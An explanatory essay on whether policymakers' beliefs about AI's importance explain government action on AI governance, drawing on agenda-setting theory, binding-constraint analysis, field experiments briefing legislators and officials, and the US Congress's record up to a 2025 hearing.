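# How policymakers' beliefs about AI's importance affect whether governments act on AI governance

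## Beliefs, priorities and government action: the terms and the question

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, institutions and international agreements through which states and companies steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the recent debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and what may come after it. Many researchers and company leaders expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across nearly all cognitive work, and then superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people at nearly all such work. Some of them fear loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Most governments have done little that matches these expectations, and people who work on AI policy disagree about why. Some think that legislators and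 officials mostly do not believe advanced AI matters much, and that governments would act if they did. Others think many governments would do little even if every minister believed it, because they lack the power, the staff or the political room to act.

When governments respond differently to AI, the difference does not by itself show that their policymakers hold different beliefs about its importance. In 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Mythos, an AI model with alarming skill at breaking into computer systems. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the head of a French think tank, gives his view of how Washington and Brussels responded in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). By his account, Anthropic and the White House met, and the US government issued an executive order, though the order nearly failed and did not cover biological risks or loss of control.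 The European Union turned instead to "sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology, and safety seemed to slip down its list of priorities. Segerie leans towards belief as the explanation, since people in his own meetings with ministers' staff asked whether Mythos was just hype. But the White House was also dealing with a company on its own soil, and no European government was. European officials could have been just as worried and still had fewer ways to act.

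### What "awareness" runs together

Advocates of more government action often speak of raising awareness. "Awareness" can mean five things: having heard a claim, believing it, treating the issue as a high priority, saying so in public, and spending money or political capital on it. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums do not even know that serious people see a large danger in advanced AI.

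Believing is a matter of what someone expects. A policymaker's belief about importance is how large, how near and how dangerous or valuable he or she expects AI's effects to be. Danger and value can point to opposite policies. A minister who expects superintelligence within five years may want a treaty to prevent it or a national programme to build it first, so a rise in belief does not by itself reveal which policy will follow. The analyst Anton Leicht's "awareness gap" concerns belief in this sense: it is the difference between how fast AI is advancing and how fast the governments of middle powers think it is. (Middle powers are states with real economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in AI, roughly the G20 without the United States and China.)

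Political scientists use the word salience for how high an issue ranks among everything a policymaker or voter has in mind, which is distinct from what they say when asked about it. American polls that Segerie collects show how much the two can differ. The share of people who told the pollster YouGov that AI would harm society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, but when Gallup asked an open question about the country's most important problem, about 1% named AI. Segerie adds that salience, though low, was rising fast by mid-2026.

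People also keep beliefs to themselves. About ten civil-society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk. They worried that officials would dismiss the whole letter if it named a risk the officials doubted. Segerie's organisation hesitated for two weeks and then declined to sign. Such groups lack common knowledge, which is what everyone in a group knows and knows that the others know. An official who doesn't know that half the room shares their worry has good reason to stay quiet. Speaking up is less risky once everybody knows who else is worried.

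Spending, the step at which a government gives something up, can mean funding a budget line, assigning a team of scarce specialists, or quarrelling with one's own party. Governments can sometimes take this step without the earlier ones. France created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and making it secure, by bringing together four existing public bodies. Campus France, the state agency that promotes French higher education abroad, notes that this took no new legal structure. A government can do that much without any minister holding a strong view about superintelligence.

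### How a problem reaches the agenda

Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems get government attention and others do not. Its founding study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), was about voters and the news media. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, the journalism professors Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 people in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly decided how to vote. They asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and compared the answers with the emphasis in the newspapers, magazines and television news that these voters used. The correlation between the emphasis issues received in major news items and the emphasis voters gave them was 0.967. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the priorities of voters who leaned to one candidate matched the news as a whole more closely than the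 news about that candidate's party.

McCombs and Shaw took their hypothesis from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press often fails to tell people what to think but "is stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". In the terms above, Cohen was saying that news coverage changes salience more easily than belief. McCombs and Shaw warned that their correlations did not prove the hypothesis, and editors may follow public concern as well as lead it. The 1972 study's data include no officials and no measure of repetition, although advocates today cite it for the idea that officials need to hear a message many times from many sources. That idea may still be true.

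John Kingdon carried the idea into government. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting* gives Kingdon's definition of the agenda as the subjects to which officials "are paying some serious attention at any given time". Kingdon's 1984 theory, as Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, summarises it, has three streams that run through a political system more or less independently:

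- The problem stream is the recognition that some condition is a problem and that government ought to deal with it.
- The policy stream is the stock of worked-out proposals, which do best when they are technically sound and easy to carry out.
- The politics stream is made up of elections, public mood, interest groups and changes of personnel.

An issue gets onto the agenda when the three streams meet during a "policy window", which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity. A crisis can open one, and so can "policy entrepreneurs", people inside or outside government who work to join a problem to a solution at a favourable moment. Belief about AI's importance belongs mainly to the problem stream. A cabinet may firmly believe that AI is important and still have no workable proposal, or have one at a time when nobody wants to act on it.

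Later work on Kingdon's theory distinguishes getting an issue onto the agenda from adopting a policy. Signé describes a model by Nicole Herweg and colleagues in which a proposal must pass through an "agenda window" and then a "decision window", where vetoes and the number of seats each party holds matter much more. Parliamentary hearings on superintelligence show that the issue is getting attention on the agenda, but they are not yet a policy decision.

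Crises also prompt government action less reliably than they seem to. Thomas Birkland found in 1998 that a dramatic event creates an opportunity for policy change only under some conditions, such as when it has a clear cause and organised groups are ready to use it. People in AI policy often hope that governments will act after a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could persuade people a larger danger is real. Segerie doubts this for much the same reason as Birkland, arguing that an event means little to officials who have no prior idea of what it might be evidence for.

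A 2024 study by Daniel Schiff tests part of this on AI, examining whether attention to AI on social media leads attention to it in the US Congress. By Signé's account, it does for AI in general and for its economic side, but not for its ethical side, even though lawmakers were paying more attention to ethics over the same period. Signé suggests that policymakers may pick up the public signals that fit what they already care about. If so, a worried public could move a legislature on jobs but not on loss of control of AI.

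### The claim that belief is what is missing

Segerie runs the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris. *Announcing CeSIA* described its mission as reducing AI risks through education and information. Segerie's 2026 post argues about as strongly as anyone has that policymakers' beliefs affect whether governments act. He says good safety practices already exist, but companies and governments do not apply them. In his view, this is because the people who make, enforce and explain AI policy mostly do not think there is a catastrophic risk, since nobody has talked to them about it. He concludes that an extra hour of work does more good in advocacy than in research. Researchers in the United States now outnumber advocates by about 3.6 to one, and he wants at least as many advocates as researchers there.

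By political will Segerie means the position of many individual policymakers on a scale with four levels:

- Level 0: the policymaker knows that serious people think there is a big problem.
- Level 1: the policymaker is convinced that AI poses existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of something comparably final.
- Level 2: the policymaker actively pushes for measures against those risks.
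- Level 3: the policymaker is a champion, who keeps pushing at some personal cost or without allies.

Segerie writes that the typical senior policymaker he meets starts below Level 0, and he counts roughly three people at Level 3 in the whole US Congress. A commenter, Mass_Driver, found the jumps between levels uneven and proposed eight levels instead, with separate ones for being concerned privately, expressing concern publicly and taking a single concrete step. Segerie accepted the change. The original scale did not separate what policymakers believe from what they say publicly. Neither version has a level for salience, so a legislator who believes in the danger but ranks it fortieth among their priorities has no clear place on either.

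Segerie thinks the people who matter are about 100 who set direction and about 1,000 around them, including staffers, cabinet advisers, think-tank experts and leading journalists. He estimates that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. He bases this on his own meetings, mostly in European and international institutions, and says he knows the United States less well. He also discloses that his think tank does the kind of work the post recommends, and asks readers to discount his views accordingly.

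Some of Segerie's evidence is weaker than he suggests. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance, 518 contained the word "cyber" and 15 the word "superintelligence". A commenter used a language model to search by meaning instead of exact words, and found that 108 submissions (7%) raised loss of control or something close to it. Segerie conceded that his search had been too narrow but maintained that under 1% used explicitly existential terms. These counts measure what organisations chose to write, and his own account of the joint letter shows that organisations leave out things they believe.

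Segerie's example of DNA synthesis may even weaken his case. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy the materials for a dangerous virus, is cheap, and its supporters have urged it for years. It appears in the US government's AI Action Plan, but no rule required it when Segerie wrote. Officials who put a measure in their own plan have heard of it and presumably think it sensible, so something other than ignorance, perhaps low salience, held it up.

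The figures he uses to show what political will could achieve have a similar problem. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt at first put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% on roughly the present course and about 7% under a strong, well-enforced international agreement. He has since raised the lower figure to about 19%. These are estimates of how much an agreement would reduce the risk if states reached one. They don't show how much reaching an agreement depends on changing minds and how much on bargaining between the United States and China.

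### The rival explanations

Besides policymakers' beliefs, four other factors could explain whether governments act on AI. The first is leverage, a government's power to change what foreign AI developers or their home governments do. A speaker at a United Nations meeting on cybersecurity said that most states may have felt left aside by debates framed around a race between the most advanced powers. The second is state capacity, the staff, skills, money and institutions a government needs to carry out a decision. The third is organised interests. Companies that would bear the cost of regulation have far more access to officials than anyone else. Segerie cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that 84 of the 97 meetings senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with industry. The fourth is distrust of the messenger, where officials know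 the claims about AGI but discount them because they come from American companies or people close to those companies.

Segerie replies to some of these objections. If officials distrust American laboratories, he says, that is a reason to send advocates who are independent of them. He also grants that pressure from voters can lead governments to act, and treats it as mostly separate from what policymakers believe. A commenter objected that elected politicians want to keep their seats, so a worried public would force them to engage with the problem whatever they initially thought. Segerie answered that this link is too loose and slow to matter much in the time available. The disagreement is partly about timelines, and someone who expects there to be decades rather than years to act has more reason to side with the commenter.

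### Binding constraints, with an example

A government may at once lack staff, leverage and the belief that AI is important. Anyone deciding where to put effort needs to find the binding constraint, the one limit whose removal would change the outcome even if the others remained. The term comes from economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued that governments of poor countries should stop working through long lists of reforms and look for the limit whose easing would do most for growth. That limit may not be the most obvious one. For example, a country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily, but abolishing the tax may do almost nothing for growth if firms see little worth investing in. Similarly, officials may know very little about AI, but informing them could change little if the government also lacks staff or leverage.

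Suppose a government adopts a measure only if belief, state capacity, leverage and political incentive each score at least 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Political incentive is the balance of votes, party interest and lobbying for or against the measure. In the invented figures below, a briefing campaign raises belief from 30 to 60 in each of two countries and changes nothing else.

| | Threshold | Government A | Government B |
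|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 50 | 30, then 60 | 30, then 60 |
| State capacity | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| Leverage | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| Political incentive | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| Acts before the campaign? | | No | No |
| Acts after the campaign? | | Yes | No |

The campaign persuaded officials equally well in both governments, but only Government A acted. Someone who studied only A would conclude that officials' beliefs had been the only obstacle to action, while someone who studied only B would conclude that briefings are useless.

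Before the campaign, extra leverage would not have led Government B to act either, because belief stood at 30. Belief and leverage both fell short, so neither was the binding limit by itself. The campaign raised belief enough to make leverage the binding limit. A campaign that leads to no government action may therefore still have removed one of two obstacles.

The table simplifies real cases. The thresholds depend on the measure. France could assemble INESIA from existing agencies with almost no leverage, but stopping a foreign company from releasing a model would take a great deal. The same government can therefore have too little belief for one measure and too little leverage for another. The four quantities also affect each other. For example, a minister who is convinced that AI matters may hire experts, which raises capacity.

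Easing one limit can also do harm. Hausmann and colleagues show that removing one distortion in an economy while others remain can leave people worse off. The AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly worries that if advocates raise alarm about AI without concrete proposals, people may respond by racing to build it and founding new AI companies. Segerie reports this worry and partly accepts it.

### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

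The best test of whether beliefs affect action would change policymakers' beliefs and nothing else. Experiments come close when they give information to randomly chosen legislators and not to others. Their results are more informative if they measure whether legislators then give up staff time or vote against their party, since ticking "very concerned" on a form requires no sacrifice. Outside experiments, the evidence that beliefs affect action is stronger if governments with similar powers and industries behave differently according to what their leaders expect of AI, and if the leaders changed their minds before the government acted. The order matters because officials who receive an AI portfolio will learn about AI, so their beliefs can also result from a decision already taken.

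If the constraint is a lack of leverage, governments that are convinced of AI's importance but have no power over developers would limit themselves to domestic measures, and would do more once they gained some hold over a supplier or an ally. If the constraint is state capacity, the problem would appear after laws pass, when posts go unfilled and no inspections take place. If organised interests are decisive, officials who express worry in private would back down when a measure starts to cost a company money, and drafts would weaken after lobbying. Distrust of the messenger is perhaps the easiest explanation to isolate. If it matters, policymakers would be more receptive to the same claim from a domestic scientist than from a Californian executive.

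A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one. If a hundred legislators sit through a briefing on AI and their government does nothing, either belief was not the binding constraint or the briefing did not produce belief. Only a direct measure of what the legislators came to think can distinguish the two. The same problem arises with schooling in development economics. Santos and Hani's *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* recounts that average schooling in developing countries rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, but on average incomes did not rise to match. This does not show that a lack of skills was never what held these countries back, because in many of them the pupils had learned very little and skills had hardly increased.

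Events such as the release of a powerful model raise a different problem. They can change several limits on government action at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of policymakers' beliefs. In the same week, news coverage may convince a minister, frighten voters and lead a company to negotiate. Comparing governments that saw the same coverage but had different powers helps separate these effects, if there is some record of what each government believed beforehand.

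## Experiments on how legislators respond to information about AI

Researchers have run few experiments that give information about AI to randomly chosen legislators and withhold it from others. The main exception is an email experiment that the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. They measured whether legislators' offices showed interest, but not what legislators believed or how they voted. Experiments on other subjects, such as veterans' benefits and local taxes, come closer to showing whether information changes what policymakers think and do.

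### Getting legislators' attention

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each office received one of six versions, chosen at random. The versions differed in what they offered the reader:

- A narrative email told a story, such as the police's wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China.
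- An expert-information email gave neutral facts about AI, with fact sheets.
- A control email gave only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website.

Each of these came in two framings, one about economic and technological competition and the other about social and ethical effects. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021. The researchers recorded who clicked the links, who registered for the webinar and who attended.

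Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email, and narratives by 34%. Schiff and Schiff conclude that narratives work as well as expert information, even on a technical subject. The ethical framing drew as much interest as the economic one, and Schiff and Schiff report that this held for both parties. Offices engaged much more if they were in professional legislatures, which have full-time staff and long sessions, or in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. The legislatures with the least staff were therefore the hardest to reach, though they probably need outside information most. State capacity seems to affect whether information about AI reaches legislators, as well as what a government can do with it.

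The 28% and 34% are increases relative to the control group, so the number of additional offices that engaged depends on how many control offices did. Few offices respond to emails like these. In the summer of 2020, the first of the pandemic, researchers sent five science emails to about 3,000 state legislators who worked on health and family issues. Of those legislators, 46% opened none of the emails, according to COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* Suppose, for illustration, that the offices in the AI experiment were split evenly into three groups of about 2,430, and that 2% of control offices engaged. About 49 control offices would then have engaged, compared with 62 that received expert information and 65 that received a story. If 10% of control offices had engaged, the story would have led about 80 additional offices to engage,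 instead of 16.

A click is also weak evidence of what a legislator believes. The person who clicked may have been an aide who never mentioned the email to the legislator. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four trials in which one of the most reliable ways to get policymakers to engage with an email was to put the legislator's name or district in the subject line, which has no bearing on whether the contents are true. In the AI experiment, the control email linked to an organisation's website, while the others linked to a story or a fact sheet, so some of the increase in clicks may be due to a more inviting link.

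Equal interest in ethics also does not mean equal priority. Daniel Schiff's dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), found that US policy discussion paid considerable attention to AI ethics, but that this attention was partly superficial and partly meant to serve innovation and competition with other countries. The emails were also about the AI of 2021, and an office that clicked on a story about facial recognition may have had no interest in superintelligence.

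### From information to public positions

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) tested whether information changes the positions legislators take, measured by whether they cosponsored bills. Legislators cosponsor a bill by adding their names to it as a public sign of support, which is a stronger commitment than a click but a weaker one than a vote against their party. In 2015 Adam Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for the Veterans Caucus of a southern state legislature and briefed 76 legislators one to one. He had prepared research on 16 pending bills and picked four at random for each legislator. Each briefing took about 15 minutes and included a one-page report on each of the four bills. Because the bills were chosen at random, Zelizer could compare how the same legislator acted on bills Zelizer had explained and on bills he had not.

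Legislators were 60% more likely to cosponsor a bill after a briefing on it, a rise of about five percentage points. In Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), a podcast interview, Zelizer says that gaining one cosponsor took conversations with about 20 legislators. One bill contained a drafting error, and legislators who heard Zelizer's critical briefing on it were less likely to cosponsor or vote for it, so they were not just being polite.

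Information had the most effect on legislators whose ideology already inclined them to support a bill, and it did not persuade those who were unlikely to support it. Briefings therefore increased polarization among legislators. If legislators respond the same way to information about AI, briefings will mostly prompt action from those who are already open to regulation or worried about technology. That could still matter a great deal, because a few active members are enough to get a bill introduced, but it would not by itself produce a majority.

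Legislators in this state shared offices, and those whose office-mates had received a briefing also became more likely to cosponsor. Zelizer estimated this indirect effect at nearly 80% of the direct one in his dissertation, and later at about 60%. In another of his experiments, a bipartisan caucus of new members discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. The discussions raised support most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Zelizer suggests that legislators normally support the other party's bills less because they are less sure what is in them, and that discussing the bills removed most of this difference. Both results fit Segerie's view that a few informed people can influence many others around them.

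Veterans' bills are an easy case, though, because they are popular and not very partisan, and none of the 737 groups that lobbied this legislature represented veterans. On an issue where companies lobby and the parties have taken sides, legislators already have reasons to support or oppose a bill, so a briefing will probably move fewer of them. Zelizer also expects less spillover between colleagues on such issues. Even veterans' bills that had support did not always become law. Student officers were losing part of a state scholarship because their military training counted towards a limit on course credits. One bill would have prevented this, but Zelizer recalls that it failed because the state could not spare about half a million dollars.

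Who gives the briefing also matters. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) reports a 2016 experiment in the same legislature. Some legislators were briefed by a caucus staffer, some by a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues, and some by no one. Both briefers gave the same information in person. The staffer's briefings raised support for the bills by about four percentage points, after the researchers adjusted for the staffer happening to brief on more popular bills. The veteran's briefings had no detectable effect, although he had good relationships in the legislature and met with 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him.

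In three further experiments, lobbyists for colleges in a north-eastern state emailed legislators about education funding, again with no effect. These are weaker evidence because they measured whether legislators posted support on Twitter, which hardly any did in either group. The face-to-face experiment compared only one staffer with one campaigner, who may have differed in charm as well as in standing. It is still the most direct evidence here that distrust of the messenger is an obstacle, because legislators responded to facts from the staffer, who worked for them, but ignored the same facts from the campaigner.

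Most people who brief legislators on advanced AI work for companies or advocacy groups, so they resemble the campaigner more than the staffer. Some of these groups report success. ControlAI, for example, reports the share of lawmakers who back its campaign after a meeting. But without a randomly chosen comparison group, it is hard to tell whether the meetings persuaded those lawmakers or whether they were already sympathetic. If the 2016 result holds for AI, advocates might do better to inform the research services and committee staff whom legislators already trust.

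### How officials weigh uncertain evidence

Zelizer's legislators were learning what a bill would do, which is mostly a matter of fact. Claims about advanced AI are forecasts, and experts disagree about them. How a policymaker should respond to uncertain evidence has a standard answer in statistics, Bayes' rule. In the simplest case it works like this:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study's finding − old estimate)

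The weight *k* is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the finding, so it lies between 0 and 1. Variance measures uncertainty. Suppose an official thinks a programme will raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a study finds 4. If the belief and the study are equally uncertain, *k* is one half and the official should move to 3. If the study's variance is three times the belief's, *k* is one quarter and the official should move only to 2.5.

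In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested how far officials depart from this rule. They surveyed 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and by video call. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid professionals and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a hypothetical school programme. They then saw invented results, randomly chosen to be better or worse than they had predicted, and gave their probabilities again. The results were shown with narrow margins of error, wide ones or none.

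The policymakers initially expected larger effects than the researchers did, and they were more certain despite knowing less about such programmes. All three groups then changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad news, and paid too little attention to margins of error. Together, these mistakes could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule would give. The range in which people were 95% sure the true effect lay was 31% narrower than it should have been.

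Applying this study's findings on school programmes to AI takes some extrapolation. Good news in the study meant a programme worked better than expected, and no one has shown that officials similarly discount news of danger. If they do, they will respond more readily to evidence that AI will raise growth than to equally good evidence that people could lose control of it. Officials' neglect of uncertainty could help or hurt advocates. An official may take a speculative date for AGI as seriously as a careful measurement, then lose faith in the people who supplied it if the date passes without AGI.

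Officials handle some signs of reliability better than others. Vivalt and Coville found that people updated their beliefs more closely in line with Bayes' rule when they saw the number of participants in a study instead of its margin of error. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested how 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, responded to studies of early childhood programmes. On average, the officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn a study's result. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, though about a quarter did not change their estimates at all. Forecasts about superintelligence have no sample size, so officials can't judge them by the cue they seem to use best.

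### When mayors acted on what they learned

Hjort and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to showing that a change in belief leads to a change in policy. In 2016 they invited 881 randomly chosen mayors at a national convention in Brasília to a 45-minute session on research about reminder letters to taxpayers. Several trials had found that such letters lead more people to pay. Another 937 mayors at the convention received no invitation. The researchers contacted municipal officials 15 to 24 months later to find out which municipalities were sending the letters.

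Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended the 45-minute session. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were sending reminder letters, and attending the session raised the probability that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points. Averaged over all invited mayors, including those who did not attend, the effect was about four points.

The session seems to have worked by changing beliefs. More than a year later, mayors who attended still had a higher opinion of reminder letters, and so did their tax officials. These mayors were no more likely to offer taxpayers financial incentives, another way to collect more tax, so the session does not seem to have worked by drawing their attention to tax collection in general. Mayors who could not run for re-election were as likely to act as those who could, so the hope of re-election does not seem to explain the result either. Hjort and colleagues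 acknowledge that a recommendation from a trusted organisation might have worked as well without any research behind it.

These mayors had few obstacles to sending the letters other than a lack of information. They had the legal power to send them, the letters cost little, and the extra tax went to their own municipality. A third of the towns in the control group were already sending them, so towns had the administrative capacity. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether a lack of information is also what holds back harder and more expensive policies, such as the childhood programmes in their other experiment.

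Most proposals on frontier AI lack several of the advantages that reminder letters had. Nobody has run trials of a licensing system for frontier developers or of a treaty on superintelligence. The costs would fall on identifiable companies and perhaps on national growth, while people everywhere would share the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. Many governments would also lack leverage. The nearest equivalents to reminder letters are cheap domestic measures, such as training a few officials to test models or asking agencies to report AI incidents. A good briefing could plausibly be enough to persuade policymakers to adopt these.

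### Does persuasion need repetition?

Because a single conversation has a small effect, advocates often conclude that officials need many. One figure they rely on is that a ten-minute conversation shifts attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. This claim appears to combine two studies of American voters by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. The ten-minute length comes from *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), an experiment with doorstep canvassers, and the 0.08 comes from *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2020), in which canvassers and voters talked about unauthorised immigrants and exchanged personal stories. In the 2020 study, conversations that used arguments alone had no effect.

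The figure comes from a real study, but that study was about prejudice among voters, not legislators or technology. It also doesn't support the inference about repetition. The effect of one conversation lasted for months, but the researchers did not test whether a second would add another 0.08. It might add less, because the people who were easiest to persuade would already have changed their minds.

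Few studies have directly tested whether sending legislators information repeatedly is more effective, and the results are mostly discouraging. In a study by Camp and colleagues, a lobbyist emailed research on the same two education programmes to many of the same legislators in two successive years. The share who publicly supported a programme was 2.4% among legislators sent research in neither year, 3.2% among those sent it in one year and 1.2% among those sent it in both. So few legislators posted anything that these differences could easily be due to chance, but they give no sign that repeated emails increased support.

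Repeated persuasion also had little effect on voters' political views in a field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). The experiment tested eight weeks of covert persuasion on a platform where 4,423 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota had enrolled to talk with an AI system. They earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, so anyone paid for all eight weeks talked to it at least 80 times. However, voters have long-standing opinions about politics, while many legislators have none about advanced AI, and repetition may work better on people who have not yet made up their minds.

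Zelizer, by contrast, found that legislators seemed to respond to repeated messages, and that a briefing and a cue from an informed colleague, whom the legislator already knew, had more effect together than they would have had separately. Taken with the failure of repeated lobbying, this suggests that hearing a claim from several trusted people matters more than hearing it several times from one advocate. There is little evidence for this, and none of it is about AI.

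If nearly half of legislators never open any of five emails, an advocate may also need many attempts to reach a legislator even once. Repeated coverage may raise an issue's salience without changing anyone's mind, much as McCombs and Shaw proposed for the news. An organisation that reports hundreds of contacts with officials may therefore be achieving something useful, but the number of contacts does not measure persuasion.

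### Shared worries, partisan remedies

Surveys of local American officials suggest that by 2023 many were already worried about AI without having been briefed on it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports on surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share who thought that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. In 2022, 37% of officials expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be good and 35% expected it to be bad. A year later, 22% expected it to be good and 55% expected it to be bad.

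Exposure to ChatGPT was not randomised, and Hatz and colleagues say that other events may have contributed to the change. But the change in one year was far larger than any the experiments produced, which suggests that officials learn more from events and the attention around them than from emails and briefings. It is less clear whether the change affected policy, since 57% of these officials thought it unlikely that they would have to make any decision about AI in the next few years, and only 30% felt well enough informed to make one.

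Democrats and Republicans in these surveys had broadly similar expectations of AI, but Democrats consistently supported regulation more. This is some evidence against the view that policymakers' beliefs about AI are mainly what keeps governments from acting. If officials who agree about what AI will do still want different policies, then convincing them all that AI is more important would leave much of the disagreement in place.

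In a survey of state legislators, the parties differed more over how government should respond to AI than over whether its risks were a major concern. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, invited the legislators from the email experiment to answer questions about AI in December 2021. Only 129 offices in 44 states replied, about 2% of those invited, and they were presumably more interested in AI than the rest. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) called its social and ethical risks a major concern, but 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation to softer measures. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building the government's own expertise in AI.

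Jacobson and colleagues name four things that can turn a shared concern into a partisan dispute: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing area of policy the issue becomes attached to. They traced these through state laws passed between 2019 and 2022. In Illinois, a bill that required employers to tell job applicants when AI was assessing their video interviews passed with support from both parties. Two years later, a group of Republicans opposed an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 law on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote after ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for major changes. The next year, some Republicans voted for a Colorado law that restricted how police and schools use facial recognition. Six academics had testified or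 submitted evidence in favour of it, and the technology's developers had few allies.

The study covers only bills that became law, so it cannot show how often party or industry opposition defeated a bill. It does show that industry sometimes supports regulation. In 2019 Idaho's Republican legislature voted unanimously to let the public inspect the algorithms used to assess defendants before trial. The sponsor first argued for the bill on grounds of racial fairness, then switched to transparency when colleagues objected. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group of bail insurers, played a central role in drafting it. Its members lose business when courts use such algorithms to release defendants without bail, so they had a commercial reason to want the law, whatever legislators believed about AI.

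## The US Congress: who came to take advanced AI seriously, and what followed

The US Congress can regulate the companies that build most frontier AI, so a lack of leverage cannot explain its inaction, though it might explain Canada's or Australia's. Its members also speak often in public, so outsiders can count how many of them discuss advanced AI and see how they describe it. If governments fail to act mainly because policymakers don't believe AI is important, Congress should have begun to pass laws on frontier AI as more members became convinced. Many more members voiced concern in 2026 than in 2023, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed any of the main bills on frontier AI safety.

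### Alarm and doubt before 2025

Most senators knew little about AI at first. During the 2023–2024 Congress, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held three closed AI briefings for all senators and nine "AI Insight Forums" because lawmakers were so far behind on the technology, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. One forum, in December 2023, was about "doomsday scenarios". *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (Omaar, 2023), given there, argued that most such scenarios stem from the idea of "God-like AI", a phrase that the investor Ian Hogarth had made popular in a newspaper article. The claim that AI might destroy humanity was therefore on the Senate's agenda about a year after ChatGPT came out, and senators heard from both sceptics and believers.

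A few House members had worried for much longer. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, warned in a 2007 speech that engineered intelligence could be more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons. He served in Congress throughout the intervening years, which suggests that one convinced member can do little alone.

Concern could also fade. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, said in 2023 that frontier AI had him "freaked out", and called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, Lieu told Politico that perhaps people should be scared, but he could not legislate without knowing what harm he was trying to stop. The task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, told Politico in April 2024 that AI's possible harms did not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world". He also called licensing frontier AI "the wrong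 path".

Politico linked this cooling to a lobbying campaign by IBM, Meta and others, who argued that strict safety rules would let China overtake America. Obernolte had talked with IBM and its allies for months. Lobbying can evidently change what legislators believe, as well as make them afraid to act on their beliefs. Lieu, by contrast, wanted to see a specific harm that a law could address. In Kingdon's terms, that is a gap in the policy stream as much as in the problem stream.

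### The hearing of 25 June 2025

The best-known sign of a change came at *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (transcript, 2025), a hearing on competition with China held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by describing a new Cold War. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, then played a clip from *The Matrix* and told colleagues that they were watching humanity fight a "rogue AI army". He said that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe, and that he was working on an AGI Safety Act.

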